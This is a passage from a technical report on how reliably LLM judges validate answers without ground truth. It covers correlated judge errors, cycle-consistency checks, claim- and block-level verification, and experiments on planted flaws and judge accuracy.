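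*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a related formula to convert n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones: n / (1 + (n − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. As n grows, this number approaches 1/φ. If φ is 0.5, even a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide to unanimous voting, because it doesn't separate errors on correct answers from errors on wrong ones.

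#### The test with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested directly whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that they had tested heavily.

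Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

Some of the shared faults were natural mistakes. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those cases. Programs from one university also shared faults with programs from the other, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, and that testing may remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

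They limit their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Still, the experiment closely parallels validation without ground truth. Some engineers had proposed differential testing for safety software, assuming the output was right whenever two programs agreed. That method can't detect faults that both programs share.

#### Why different checks can do better than repeated ones

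*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and shows that this diversity makes simultaneous failure less likely. The reason is easiest to see with two different checks, A and B, on a wrong answer. If the answer passes them with probabilities q_A and q_B, then averaged over all wrong answers

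probability that both accept = f_A f_B + covariance of q_A and q_B

For two independent samples from the same judge, the covariance is the variance of q, which can't be negative. Resampling can therefore never catch more wrong answers than independence predicts. Two different checks can catch more if answers that easily pass one tend to fail the other. For example, a vague answer may pass a check for errors but fail a check for completeness, while a detailed but made-up answer may pass the completeness check and fail the error check. This is the best theoretical argument for UQ's three different prompts. It holds only if the prompts detect different faults, which is less certain when the same model answers all of them.

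### The order of the stages

Reordering a cascade changes its cost but not its accepted set, unless the judge sees earlier verdicts or a model revises the answer between stages. To calculate the cost, let c1, c2 and c3 be the costs of three stages, a1 the share of answers that pass the first, and a2 the share of those that also pass the second. The expected cost per answer is

c1 + a1 c2 + a1 a2 c3

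Suppose cycle consistency takes four model calls (one to infer the question and three for verdicts), while the fact/logic and correctness checks take three each. Suppose also that 90% of answers pass cycle consistency, 60% pass the fact/logic check and 20% pass the correctness check, all independently. In UQ's order, the expected number of calls per answer is 4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 3, or about 8.3. In the reverse order, which runs the strictest check first, it is 3 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 4, or about 4.1, roughly half as many.

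The general rule comes from comparing two neighboring stages. Stage A should come before stage B if c_A + a_A c_B is less than c_B + a_B c_A, which rearranges to

c_A / (1 − a_A) < c_B / (1 − a_B)

Each side is the cost of a stage divided by the share of answers it rejects, so the stage with the lowest cost per rejection should go first. If the checks are correlated, a stage's pass rate depends on which stages ran earlier, so the rule is only approximate.

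Stopping at the first no also reduces the number of calls within a stage. With the judge from the first table (r = 50%, f = 27%) and independent votes, a unanimous vote of three takes about 1.4 calls per answer on average instead of three. However, the skipped verdicts would have helped measure how strongly the judge's errors are correlated.

### Retrying until an answer passes

All the calculations so far assume that each answer gets one chance. If a model can keep submitting new answers to the same question, even a strict validator will eventually accept a wrong one. Suppose the model can't solve the question, so all N attempts are wrong, and each passes independently with probability f. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is

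1 − (1 − f)^N

If a validator has a probability f = 27% of accepting a wrong answer, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten independent wrong answers is 96%. Requiring three independent votes to be unanimous cuts f to about 2%, but the chance is still 18% after ten wrong answers and 86% after a hundred. The same formula, 1 − (1 − f)^n for n wrong answers, applies when many models each submit one answer, as on UQ's website, although the attempts aren't independent if the models share errors.

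Retrying doesn't always lower precision. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a particular question is correct with probability p. The first attempt to pass is then correct with probability pr / (pr + (1 − p)f), regardless of how many failed before it. Retrying yields more accepted answers, but it can't make them more reliable than this.

Precision does fall with the number of attempts once we mix easy and hard questions. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this with short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the tasks' standard unit tests as the validator and a larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Models usually solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. The remaining tasks were mostly hard ones, on which a program that passed the unit tests was more likely to be wrong.

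In their theoretical model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. An attempt has an 87% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The validator accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time. This rate falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, and eventually approaches 37%, the precision on hard tasks alone.

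The best number of attempts can therefore be small even if computing is free. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for accepting a wrong program at four times the reward for accepting a correct one, all four models they compared did best with five or fewer attempts. They also found that weaker models produced a higher share of false positives. If a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model cannot match it by retrying.

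Their validator never rejected a correct program, which is a favorable case. A validator with low recall sends more solvable questions back for another attempt, and each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. In a pool of unsolved questions, most may be like the hard tasks from the start. Reports of a validated answer should therefore include how many attempts came before it.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

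These formulas all need r, f and the base rate, and measuring those values seems to require the missing ground truth. Statisticians have found a partial way around this, mostly for medical tests, by using the pattern of agreement between several judges.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often the people who fill in patient records make errors when the true response is unavailable. Applied to judges of model answers, the method works as follows:

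1. Guess how likely each answer is to be correct, for example from the share of judges that accept it.
2. Treat these guesses as if they were known, and calculate the base rate and each judge's recall and false-accept rate.
3. Use Bayes' rule with the new rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct. A reliable judge's verdict now counts for more than an unreliable one's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

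The data can determine the unknowns only if they supply at least as many independent numbers. With two judges and one pool of answers, they supply three: how often both accept, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. But the base rate and each judge's recall and false-accept rate make five unknowns. A third judge raises both counts to seven, which is enough to solve for all the unknowns in most cases.

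Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found another solution that needs only two tests, both applied to two populations with different rates of disease. The second population supplies three more numbers but adds only one unknown, its own disease rate, so there are six numbers and six unknowns. For model answers, the two populations could be replies to easy and hard questions.

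*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) explains that this approach assumes the tests are equally accurate in both populations. That is doubtful for model answers, because wrong answers to hard questions may be more convincing. The approach also assumes that, among people with the same disease status, one test's result doesn't help predict the other's. Dawid and Skene's method needs the same kind of independence, and shared errors violate it.

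This method can fail badly when judges make the same errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, and three judges all accept those 100, along with the same 50 wrong answers, and reject the other 850. The data then contain 150 answers with three yes votes and 850 with none. The best-fitting model has a base rate of 15% and three perfect judges. The true base rate is 10%, and a third of the accepted answers are wrong. Adding judges that make the same errors would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

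Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied what happens when this kind of independence fails. If two observers share errors and a third doesn't, the method tends to overestimate the accuracy of the first two and underestimate that of the third. In a panel of language models, two closely related judges could therefore outweigh the one judge that detects their shared mistake.

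Weighting the votes better helps only a little. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-based weights on a panel of nine models. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

A few expert grades can reveal errors that can't be detected from the agreement pattern. In the example with 150 accepted answers, the estimated error rate was zero, but an expert who graded a random sample of 20 would find six or seven wrong on average.

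## Experiments on cycle consistency

Nie and colleagues never tested their cycle consistency check alone, but other researchers have run many experiments on the same idea. In each, a model converts something into another form and back, and the researchers compare the output with the original. The results depend heavily on what the model has to recover.

### From back-translation to question filtering

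Cycle consistency is familiar from translation. If you can't read Finnish, you can check a Finnish version of your letter by having someone translate it back into English. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025) credits a 2006 paper by van Zaanen and Zwarts with using this round trip to judge machine translation without a reference translation.

Back-translation can miss errors. Suppose a letter mentions a river bank and the first translator uses the Finnish word for a financial bank. The second translator will turn it back into "bank", which hides the mistake. Back-translation can also make a good translation look wrong, because the text may come back in different words. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a round trip isn't always a reliable guide to whether the first translation was correct.

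Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, applied the idea to questions and answers. They wanted a large supply of machine-made questions about short passages, to train other models. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) sets out the method in three steps:

1. A model picks a phrase from the passage to serve as the answer.
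2. A second model writes a question that the phrase would answer.
3. A third model answers the question from the passage. The pair survives only if this answer matches the original phrase.

The best model that Alberti and colleagues trained on such pairs came within half a percentage point of human scores on SQuAD2, a standard reading test. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) used the same filter with GPT-4 and describes it as raising precision but possibly lowering recall. Lower recall hardly matters for training data, because a model can always write more questions.

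Unlike a check on unsolved questions, the filter compares two answers that must both come from the same short passage, so their agreement reflects more than the model's own beliefs.

### Recovering a number or recovering a topic

Two different checks are called cycle consistency. An example from *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference. The task is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers whose sum is 69. The correct answer is 21, because 21 + 23 + 25 = 69. In 40 attempts, a model answered 21 only 16 times and 23, the middle number, 24 times, so a majority vote would choose the wrong answer.

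The first kind of check hides the number 69. The model gets the rest of the question and a candidate answer, and has to work out the missing sum. If the smallest number is 21, the sum is 69, which matches the question. If the smallest number is 23, the sum is 23 + 25 + 27 = 75, which doesn't. Jiang and colleagues ran this check ten times for each candidate. The model recovered 69 every time from 21 and never from 23.

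The second kind of check, which UQ uses, has a model infer the question from the answer. Suppose the wrong answer reads: "The three odd numbers add up to 69. Since 69 / 3 = 23, the smallest is 23." A model could reconstruct the question from this, including the sum. A correct solution would lead to the same question, so both answers pass. Shortening the answers doesn't help, because a model couldn't infer the question from either the wrong "23" or the correct "21" alone.

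The first check therefore tests whether the answer is right, and the second tests only whether it is relevant. To see why hiding a number works, let x be the hidden number and f(x) the correct answer. A wrong candidate c differs from f(x), so no valid calculation can lead from c back to x. A wrong answer can pass only if the model makes a mistake when working backward or guesses the number.

Correct answers have no such guarantee. If several values of x give the same answer, the model can't determine which one was in the question. For example, "yes" is the correct answer to whether 69 is odd, but it fits every other odd number too.

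### Experiments with hidden numbers

In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of check on arithmetic word problems. An OpenAI model produced five candidate answers to each problem. The researchers then hid each number in the problem in turn, and the model tried ten times to recover it from each candidate. They chose the candidate with the most successful recoveries as the final answer.

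The check raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 60.8% to 65.1%. Simple voting could also provide most of that gain. Using the check only to choose between the top two answers from a majority vote raised accuracy from 78.0% to just 78.3%.

Weng and colleagues also separately analyzed the problems for which the model had produced one correct answer and at least one wrong one. The table shows how often the check picked the correct answer, compared with a random choice.

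| Problem set | Random choice | Hidden-number check |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.7% | 58.9% |
| SVAMP | 39.4% | 58.4% |
| AQUA | 36.9% | 51.2% |
| AddSub | 46.9% | 74.0% |
| SingleEq | 43.3% | 74.5% |
| MultiArith | 45.6% | 89.0% |

The check clearly helps, but on GSM8K it still picked a wrong answer 41% of the time when a correct one was available.

One difficulty is that some questions contain irrelevant numbers. In an example from the paper, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and the question is how much she earns at the weekend. Friday's hours don't affect the result, so they can't be recovered from any answer. This does little harm when candidate answers are compared with each other, because it affects them all equally. But a validator that required every number to be recovered would reject the correct answer.

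Jiang and colleagues combined the two directions by multiplying a candidate's share of the ordinary votes by its share of the successful recoveries and taking the square root. In the example with the odd numbers, this gives 0.63 for 21 and almost zero for 23. Across six problem sets, models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from a correct candidate as from a wrong one. Treating one recovery as an acceptance gives a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise precision from a base rate of 10% to only 18%. A model that never miscalculated or guessed would do far better, so the low ratio mostly reflects the weaknesses of models from 2023.

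The gain over majority voting was small and shrank as the models improved. Average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% with the weakest of three OpenAI models, and from 91.6% to 91.9% with GPT-4. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, majority voting got 505 problems wrong. In 211 of these, no attempt was correct, so no selection method could have helped. In the other 294, at least one attempt was correct, and the combined method reduced these errors only to 240.

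These experiments all involve choosing the best of several candidates, whereas a validator has to decide whether a single answer is good enough. *BiVerify* (2026) describes a system closer to a validator. Its backward check uses mathematical tools to test the final answer against the conditions in the question. For the answer 23, this check would add 23, 25 and 27 and compare the total with 69. The system also checks the solution in the forward direction and accepts a candidate only if it passes both checks.

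This method is harder to apply outside arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues tried hiding a word instead of a number in two simple tasks, one about dates and one about the last letters of words. This improved accuracy over voting by about one percentage point or less. They note that the word to hide is difficult to choose in more complicated questions. For instance, it is not obvious what to hide in a question about the first road from Sweden to Finland.

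### Reconstructing the whole question

Reconstructing the whole question can detect false answers if the answer doesn't reveal the question. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three kinds of question: who acted in a film, who wrote a book and when, and what the capital of a country is. GPT-3 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 supplied the answers. One or more models were then given a few examples of the task and the answer without its question, and each tried five times to write the question. A program measured how similar in meaning these questions were to the original, and the method rejected the answer if the average similarity was too low.

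This works for films because a list of actors doesn't include the title. A model that has learned the real cast can name the film from it, but an invented cast leads to a different film or none.

Yehuda and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 0.5. When all three models reconstructed the question, AUC was 0.82 to 0.87 for films, 0.71 to 0.82 for books, and at least 0.95 for capitals. This order would be expected if the main problem is that several questions can share an answer, since an author can publish two books in a year, whereas a capital belongs to one country. The researchers list this among the method's limitations.

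Even when the AUC is good, many accepted answers can be wrong. The smaller version of Llama 2 got 87% of the film questions wrong. Across all its answers to those questions, the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected averaged 81%. If both were 81%, only 39% of the accepted answers would be correct.

Yehuda and colleagues also compared their method with SelfCheckGPT, which asks the model the original question several more times and looks for disagreement. SelfCheckGPT did slightly worse on films, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.82. In many cases the model had repeated its mistake. This fits the theoretical argument that a different check can catch errors that repetition misses.

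The backward method handled partly true answers poorly. If a model listed a film's entire cast and added one actor who wasn't in it, the list still led back to the right film.

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang et al., 2026) retested InterrogateLLM on eight newer open models and seven benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, programming and software tool use. InterrogateLLM's average AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.74 across the models, the best of six methods that need no training. It was only slightly ahead of semantic entropy (0.69 to 0.72), which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies.

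An AUC of 0.72 is low for a validator. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the method could accept about 66% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is again about 2. A stricter threshold would raise the ratio but reject more correct answers.

*CCQA* (2025) uses reconstructed questions to help small models with reasoning problems. When a model's answers have no clear majority, CCQA generates a question from each solution and picks the solution whose question is closest to the original. The odd-number example suggests a limit to this approach. If both solutions mention that the numbers add up to 69, the reconstructed questions can't show which solution is right.

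### Describing code and writing it again

Programming allows a stricter comparison because one can run the regenerated code. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had a model describe a piece of working code in at most 128 characters, then deleted the code and had the same model rewrite it from the description. The round trip succeeded if the new code passed the program's tests.

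Across seven models, the success rate correlated at 0.96 with scores on HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. This shows that round trips can rank models, but not that they can tell one model's correct answers from its wrong ones, as a validator must.

Most round trips failed even though they began with correct code. The best model, DeepSeekCoder, succeeded in 40% of them, although it solved 76% of the same problems when given the benchmark's own descriptions. A validator that worked this way would have rejected 60% of these correct programs. Allamanis and colleagues give two reasons for the lower success rate. The benchmark's descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which the model's descriptions may lack, and writing a description introduces errors.

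Success can also be meaningless. A model that copied out the code instead of describing it would get a perfect score, which is like answering a question by restating it. The 128-character limit makes copying harder.

A model can also infer the code from the surrounding program alone. To measure this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with the words "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the resulting success rate from the original one. The description accounted for 30 of DeepSeekCoder's 40 percentage points, but none of the 8 points for PaLM 2-S, the weakest model. A validator for written answers could use a similar control by deleting every sentence that restates the question before a model tries to infer the question from the answer.

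Newer models still make errors in round trips. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested whether models could work out what a program does to an input and then recover the input from the result. The models lost information or invented details, even with better prompts, extra training or a chance to reconsider.

In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), models turned arithmetic expressions into short stories and back. GPT-5 turned (F + H) × (10 + F/E) into a story about glazing trays of cookies and brownies, then turned the story back into (F + H) (F/E + 10). The two expressions are mathematically the same, but the round trip counted as a failure because the checking program needed a multiplication sign. In another case, several models read a story and all put the same wrong letter in the expression, which suggests that the story was at fault. A round trip can therefore fail in the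 first step, the return step or the comparison.

### Round trips through formal language

Round trips have become a common way to check whether a formal statement matches the original mathematics, which Lean can't do. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often a statement compiles but doesn't match. It accepted only statements that compiled in Lean and that two judges from different model families found faithful. For one AI agent, the acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points below the compilation rate. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 of those points came from real translation errors.

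*FMC* (2025) uses a round trip because models are better at translating Lean into ordinary language than the reverse, and because comparing two statements in ordinary language is fairly easy. The typical errors it aims to catch are missing conditions, wrong assumptions and wrong conclusions.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) gives the model that translates back only the Lean code, not the textbook, so it can't copy the original wording. A judge then decides whether each version logically implies the other. If the back-translation implies the original but not the reverse, the Lean statement is stronger than the textbook's, which is acceptable. If the back-translation doesn't imply the original, the formal statement normally gets the lowest score. This test is stricter than checking whether two questions share a topic, and would catch a theorem about all continuous functions that had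 been narrowed to only some of them.

*ITPEval* (2026) uses a weaker standard. It has models formalize a theorem, describe the result in ordinary language, and formalize that description again, then checks whether the formal statements compile. For Lean, only about 11% compiled at each of the two formal steps. *ITPEval* treats compilation as only a coarse signal, since two statements can both compile and mean different things.

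### How often wrong translations survive

The hardest errors to detect are those a model makes in both directions. Suppose a model always misreads "smallest" as "middle" in the problem about odd numbers. It divides 69 by 3 and answers 23. In the return step, it multiplies 23 by 3 and recovers 69, so the wrong answer passes even the check with a hidden number. Yehuda and colleagues saw the same problem with facts: a model that had invented an answer could still recover the question from it. Using several models for the return step reduced the problem.

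*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) provides enough data to estimate how often errors survive. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logical formulas, back into English, and into formulas again. A program then tested whether the two formulas were logically equivalent. If they weren't, a model tried to find and repair the faulty step, up to three times.

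As a separate check, a small language model compared each original rule with its English back-translation and flagged the rules whose meaning had changed. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, combine both models and both sets of rules.

| | Passed the round trip | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 321 | 52 | 373 |
| Drift | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Total | 378 | 75 | 453 |

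The round-trip check accepted 86% of the translations without drift, but also 71% of those with drift, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The share of translations without drift was 82% overall and 85% among those that passed.

These figures may be too pessimistic. The small model that detects drift also makes mistakes, especially on legal language. In addition, the repairs gave each faulty translation several chances to pass, much as if a model kept submitting answers until the validator accepted one. Before repairs, only 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the set of rules. Still, Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherently cannot detect some errors. If the first translation drops a condition from a rule, the back-translation and the second formula will lack it too, so the two formulas will agree even though both are wrong.

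Identifying which step caused a failure was also unreliable. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to examine the three steps in order and stop at the first error, it attributed the failure to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. Those shares fell to 9% and 16% when it was instructed to consider all three steps together.

In *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), human reviewers also found errors that had survived a round trip. Models translated software engineering dilemmas into Prolog, a logic programming language, and then reconstructed the dilemmas from the programs. The researchers discarded 1,501 programs whose reconstructions weren't similar enough to the originals. Three experts then reviewed a random sample of 120 dilemmas that had passed this and every other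 filter, and judged that the program matched the dilemma in 88% of cases.

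## Experiments on fact and logic checks

UQ's fact/logic check is a single prompt that asks the judge to read the whole answer and look for important errors. Other researchers have split answers into parts or looked up the claims in them. Experiments with planted or labeled errors show how much these methods help.

These experiments usually report a detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the check rejects (100% minus the false-accept rate). The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that the check rejects (100% minus recall), because a check that rejects every answer detects every error.

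### Four ways to look for errors

Suppose an answer contains this sentence: "The bridge opened in 1894 and closed in 1931, so it was in use for 47 years (Lindqvist, 1985)." The subtraction is wrong, because the difference is 37 years. The dates may also be wrong, and Lindqvist's work may not exist.

In a one-pass check, the judge reads the whole answer and reports any errors. This takes little compute and lets the judge check how the parts fit together, but the judge may miss one bad sentence in a long answer.

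A claim-level check splits the sentence into claims: the bridge opened in 1894, it closed in 1931, it was in use for 47 years, and Lindqvist reported this in 1985. The judge then rules on each claim separately. An early example is Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them separately and revises the draft. SelfCheckGPT, also from 2023, compares repeated answers sentence by sentence.

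A step-level check of the reasoning takes the two dates as given and tests whether "47 years" follows from them. ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests this kind of check on solutions to mathematics problems in which experts have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. The judge has to find that step or report that there is none.

The fourth method is to look the claims up. Only this method can show whether Lindqvist's work exists.

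Splitting an answer gives the judge more chances to find an error, but also more chances to reject a correct answer. Suppose the judge rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 40% of false ones, and its errors are independent. A correct answer with 20 claims passes with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. An answer with 19 true claims and one false one passes with probability 0.95^19 × 0.4, or 15%. The likelihood ratio for an acceptance is 0.95 / 0.4, or about 2.4, however many true claims surround the false one. Longer answers lower recall without making an acceptance stronger evidence that the answer is correct. So splitting is worthwhile only if the judge misses fewer errors in short pieces than in the whole.

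Splitting also can't reveal what an answer leaves out. If a proof covers positive numbers but omits negative ones, every sentence in it may still be true.

### Database queries, whole and in blocks

Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, tested splitting on database queries. A query is a short program that retrieves data, such as the most popular course in each university department. It can run without complaint and still answer a different question from the one the user asked. Their system, DecoVal, works as follows:

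1. A program splits the query into smaller queries, or blocks, that recombine into exactly the original. (If a language model did the splitting, it could quietly change the query.)
2. A model writes a requirement for each block, based on the user's question and the later blocks that use its output. It doesn't see the block's own code, so it can't simply describe what the code does, errors included.
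3. The judge decides whether each block meets its requirement.
4. DecoVal accepts the query only if every block passes.

The researchers collected 305 model-written queries, one per question, from two benchmarks with known results. DecoVal couldn't split five of them. Of the other 300, 61 were correct and 239 wrong, a base rate of 20%. The table shows results calculated from the published counts, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

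| Method | Recall | False-accept rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the query back into a question and compare | 95% | 82% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Judge the whole query once | 90% | 74% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Judge the whole query several times, unanimous vote | 90% | 65% | 1.4 | 26% |
| Judge it in blocks (DecoVal) | 87% | 59% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Run each block on invented data | 25% | 8% | 3.1 | 44% |

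When GPT-5.6 Sol judged whole queries, it detected about a quarter of the wrong ones, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Judging in blocks raised the detection rate to 41% and the false-alarm rate to 13%.

Zhang and colleagues report that 92% of the queries DecoVal rejects are wrong (its precision) and that it rejects 40% of all wrong queries (its recall). But only 27% of the queries it accepts are correct, barely more than the 20% before the check.

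Much of the gain from splitting came from extra verdicts. Judging the whole query as many times as DecoVal has blocks caught 22 more wrong queries than judging it once. DecoVal caught another 14.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Across the three models, splitting the queries into about four blocks raised the detection rate by 7 to 17 percentage points. Splitting them into about eight blocks raised it by 27 to 35 points over whole queries, but recall fell by 29 to 35 points. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average of the detection rate and recall hardly changed with block size, so splitting mostly made the judge stricter, as a different threshold would have done.

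Some errors are detectable only when the judge sees the whole query. In one example, an early step kept some unmatched rows, and a later step turned each of them into an extra line in the result. Each step looked right on its own, so DecoVal accepted the query, but the judge that saw both steps together rejected it. The whole-query check caught 13 wrong queries that DecoVal missed, so requiring both checks to pass raised the number caught from 97 to 110. It also rejected one or two additional correct queries.

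The biggest improvement came from running the code. A model writes a small test database and the result a correct query should return, and a program compares this with the actual result. When applied to DecoVal's blocks, this method accepted only 8% of the wrong queries but also rejected three quarters of the correct ones. The model can make mistakes in the test data or the expected result, and with four blocks it has four chances to do so.

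Splitting helped people more than it helped the models. In a small study with 20 students who knew the query language, participants caught 4 of 11 errors when queries were shown whole and 10 of 11 when they were split into blocks. They accepted all the correct queries either way. In one of the planted errors, the query listed only one course when several tied for the highest enrollment.

The models' real precision may be somewhat higher than the table shows. Zhang and colleagues note that the reference answers in such benchmarks are often wrong, so some of the queries counted as wrong may be correct.

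### Planted flaws in research designs

A faulty research plan may contain no false statement, whereas a faulty query gives a wrong result on some database. This makes the plan a closer match to many answers to unsolved questions. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and had a model plant one flaw in a copy of each. A typical description is about 1,050 words long, and a typical edit changes 2% of the text. For example, an edit might give one method more tuning than the method it is compared with, or break a condition that a theorem needs.

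The judge compares both versions and picks the sounder one, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. It scores a point only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Over 1,858 pairs, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although 66% of its individual choices were right.

The judges had often noticed the flaw. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice named the planted flaw 92% of the time. It could find the flaw but didn't always treat it as decisive. In one example, the altered design left certain failures out of the results. A judge called this a "red flag" in one order and praised it as a good solution in the other.

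Ebadian and colleagues found several recurring reasons why judges chose the flawed version. Judges mistook extra detail for rigor, assumed that common practice was valid, or repeated the design's own justification for the flawed step. Some relied on a false memory of the original paper. The preference for detail is the weakness already suspected in UQ's correctness check.

A validator's task is harder because it must judge one answer without a sound version to compare it with. The researchers tested this on 1,000 pairs of original and flawed designs by having models score each design separately from 0 to 100. With Opus 5, the best model, the original received the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment set no pass mark, so it had no false-alarm rate. If the scores of sound and flawed designs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between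 the two averages would accept about 64% of sound designs and 36% of flawed ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.8.

These results are not typical of all flaws. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models found easy, which lowers the scores. From a review by people with graduate training in the field, they also estimate that 14% of the pairs are not valid tests, usually because the edit doesn't clearly make the design worse. But they consider their accuracy figures optimistic because a real plan may have several flaws that interact.

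Accuracy rose on the harder pairs when the prompt disclosed that one design was flawed, and rose further when it named the type of flaw. This supports UQ's decision to use a separate prompt to look for errors. But a validator's prompt can't disclose a flaw in the same way, because no one knows beforehand whether the answer has one. A judge told to expect an error in every answer will probably report errors in correct answers too.

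### Is judging easier than answering?

UQ relies on the idea that a model can judge an answer it couldn't have produced. This is clearly true of some problems, such as factoring a large number, where finding the factors is hard but multiplying them checks the answer. It is less clear for an essay-length answer with no such test.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, compared how models judged answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves and to questions they had got wrong. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people graded the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then acted as judges, and the majority of five verdicts counted as the judgment.

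The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human graders. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
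| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong. A human-written reference raised agreement to between 0.56 and 0.81 on the same questions. The judges could therefore grade the responses well enough once they knew the answer, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't by itself explain the poor grading.

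The judges did somewhat better when they had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.30 on this task for questions it had answered incorrectly, compared with 0.78 for questions it had answered correctly. A judge can therefore sometimes recognize the better of two answers to a question it got wrong, but this is of limited use to a validator that sees answers one at a time.

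The experiment is also relevant to UQ's correctness check, in which the judge first works out its own solution. When GPT-4o compared pairs using its own answer as the reference, agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.86 if that answer was correct and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 if it was wrong. On an unsolved question, the judge's own solution is usually wrong. The results for grading single responses were less consistent, and two of the smaller judges improved slightly even when their own answer was wrong. The judges also accepted wrong responses more often when they had written those responses themselves.

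These models date from 2024, and newer ones can answer many more questions. That should make them better at judging answers to ordinary questions. It should help less with UQ's questions, because the selection process removed those that models seemed able to solve.

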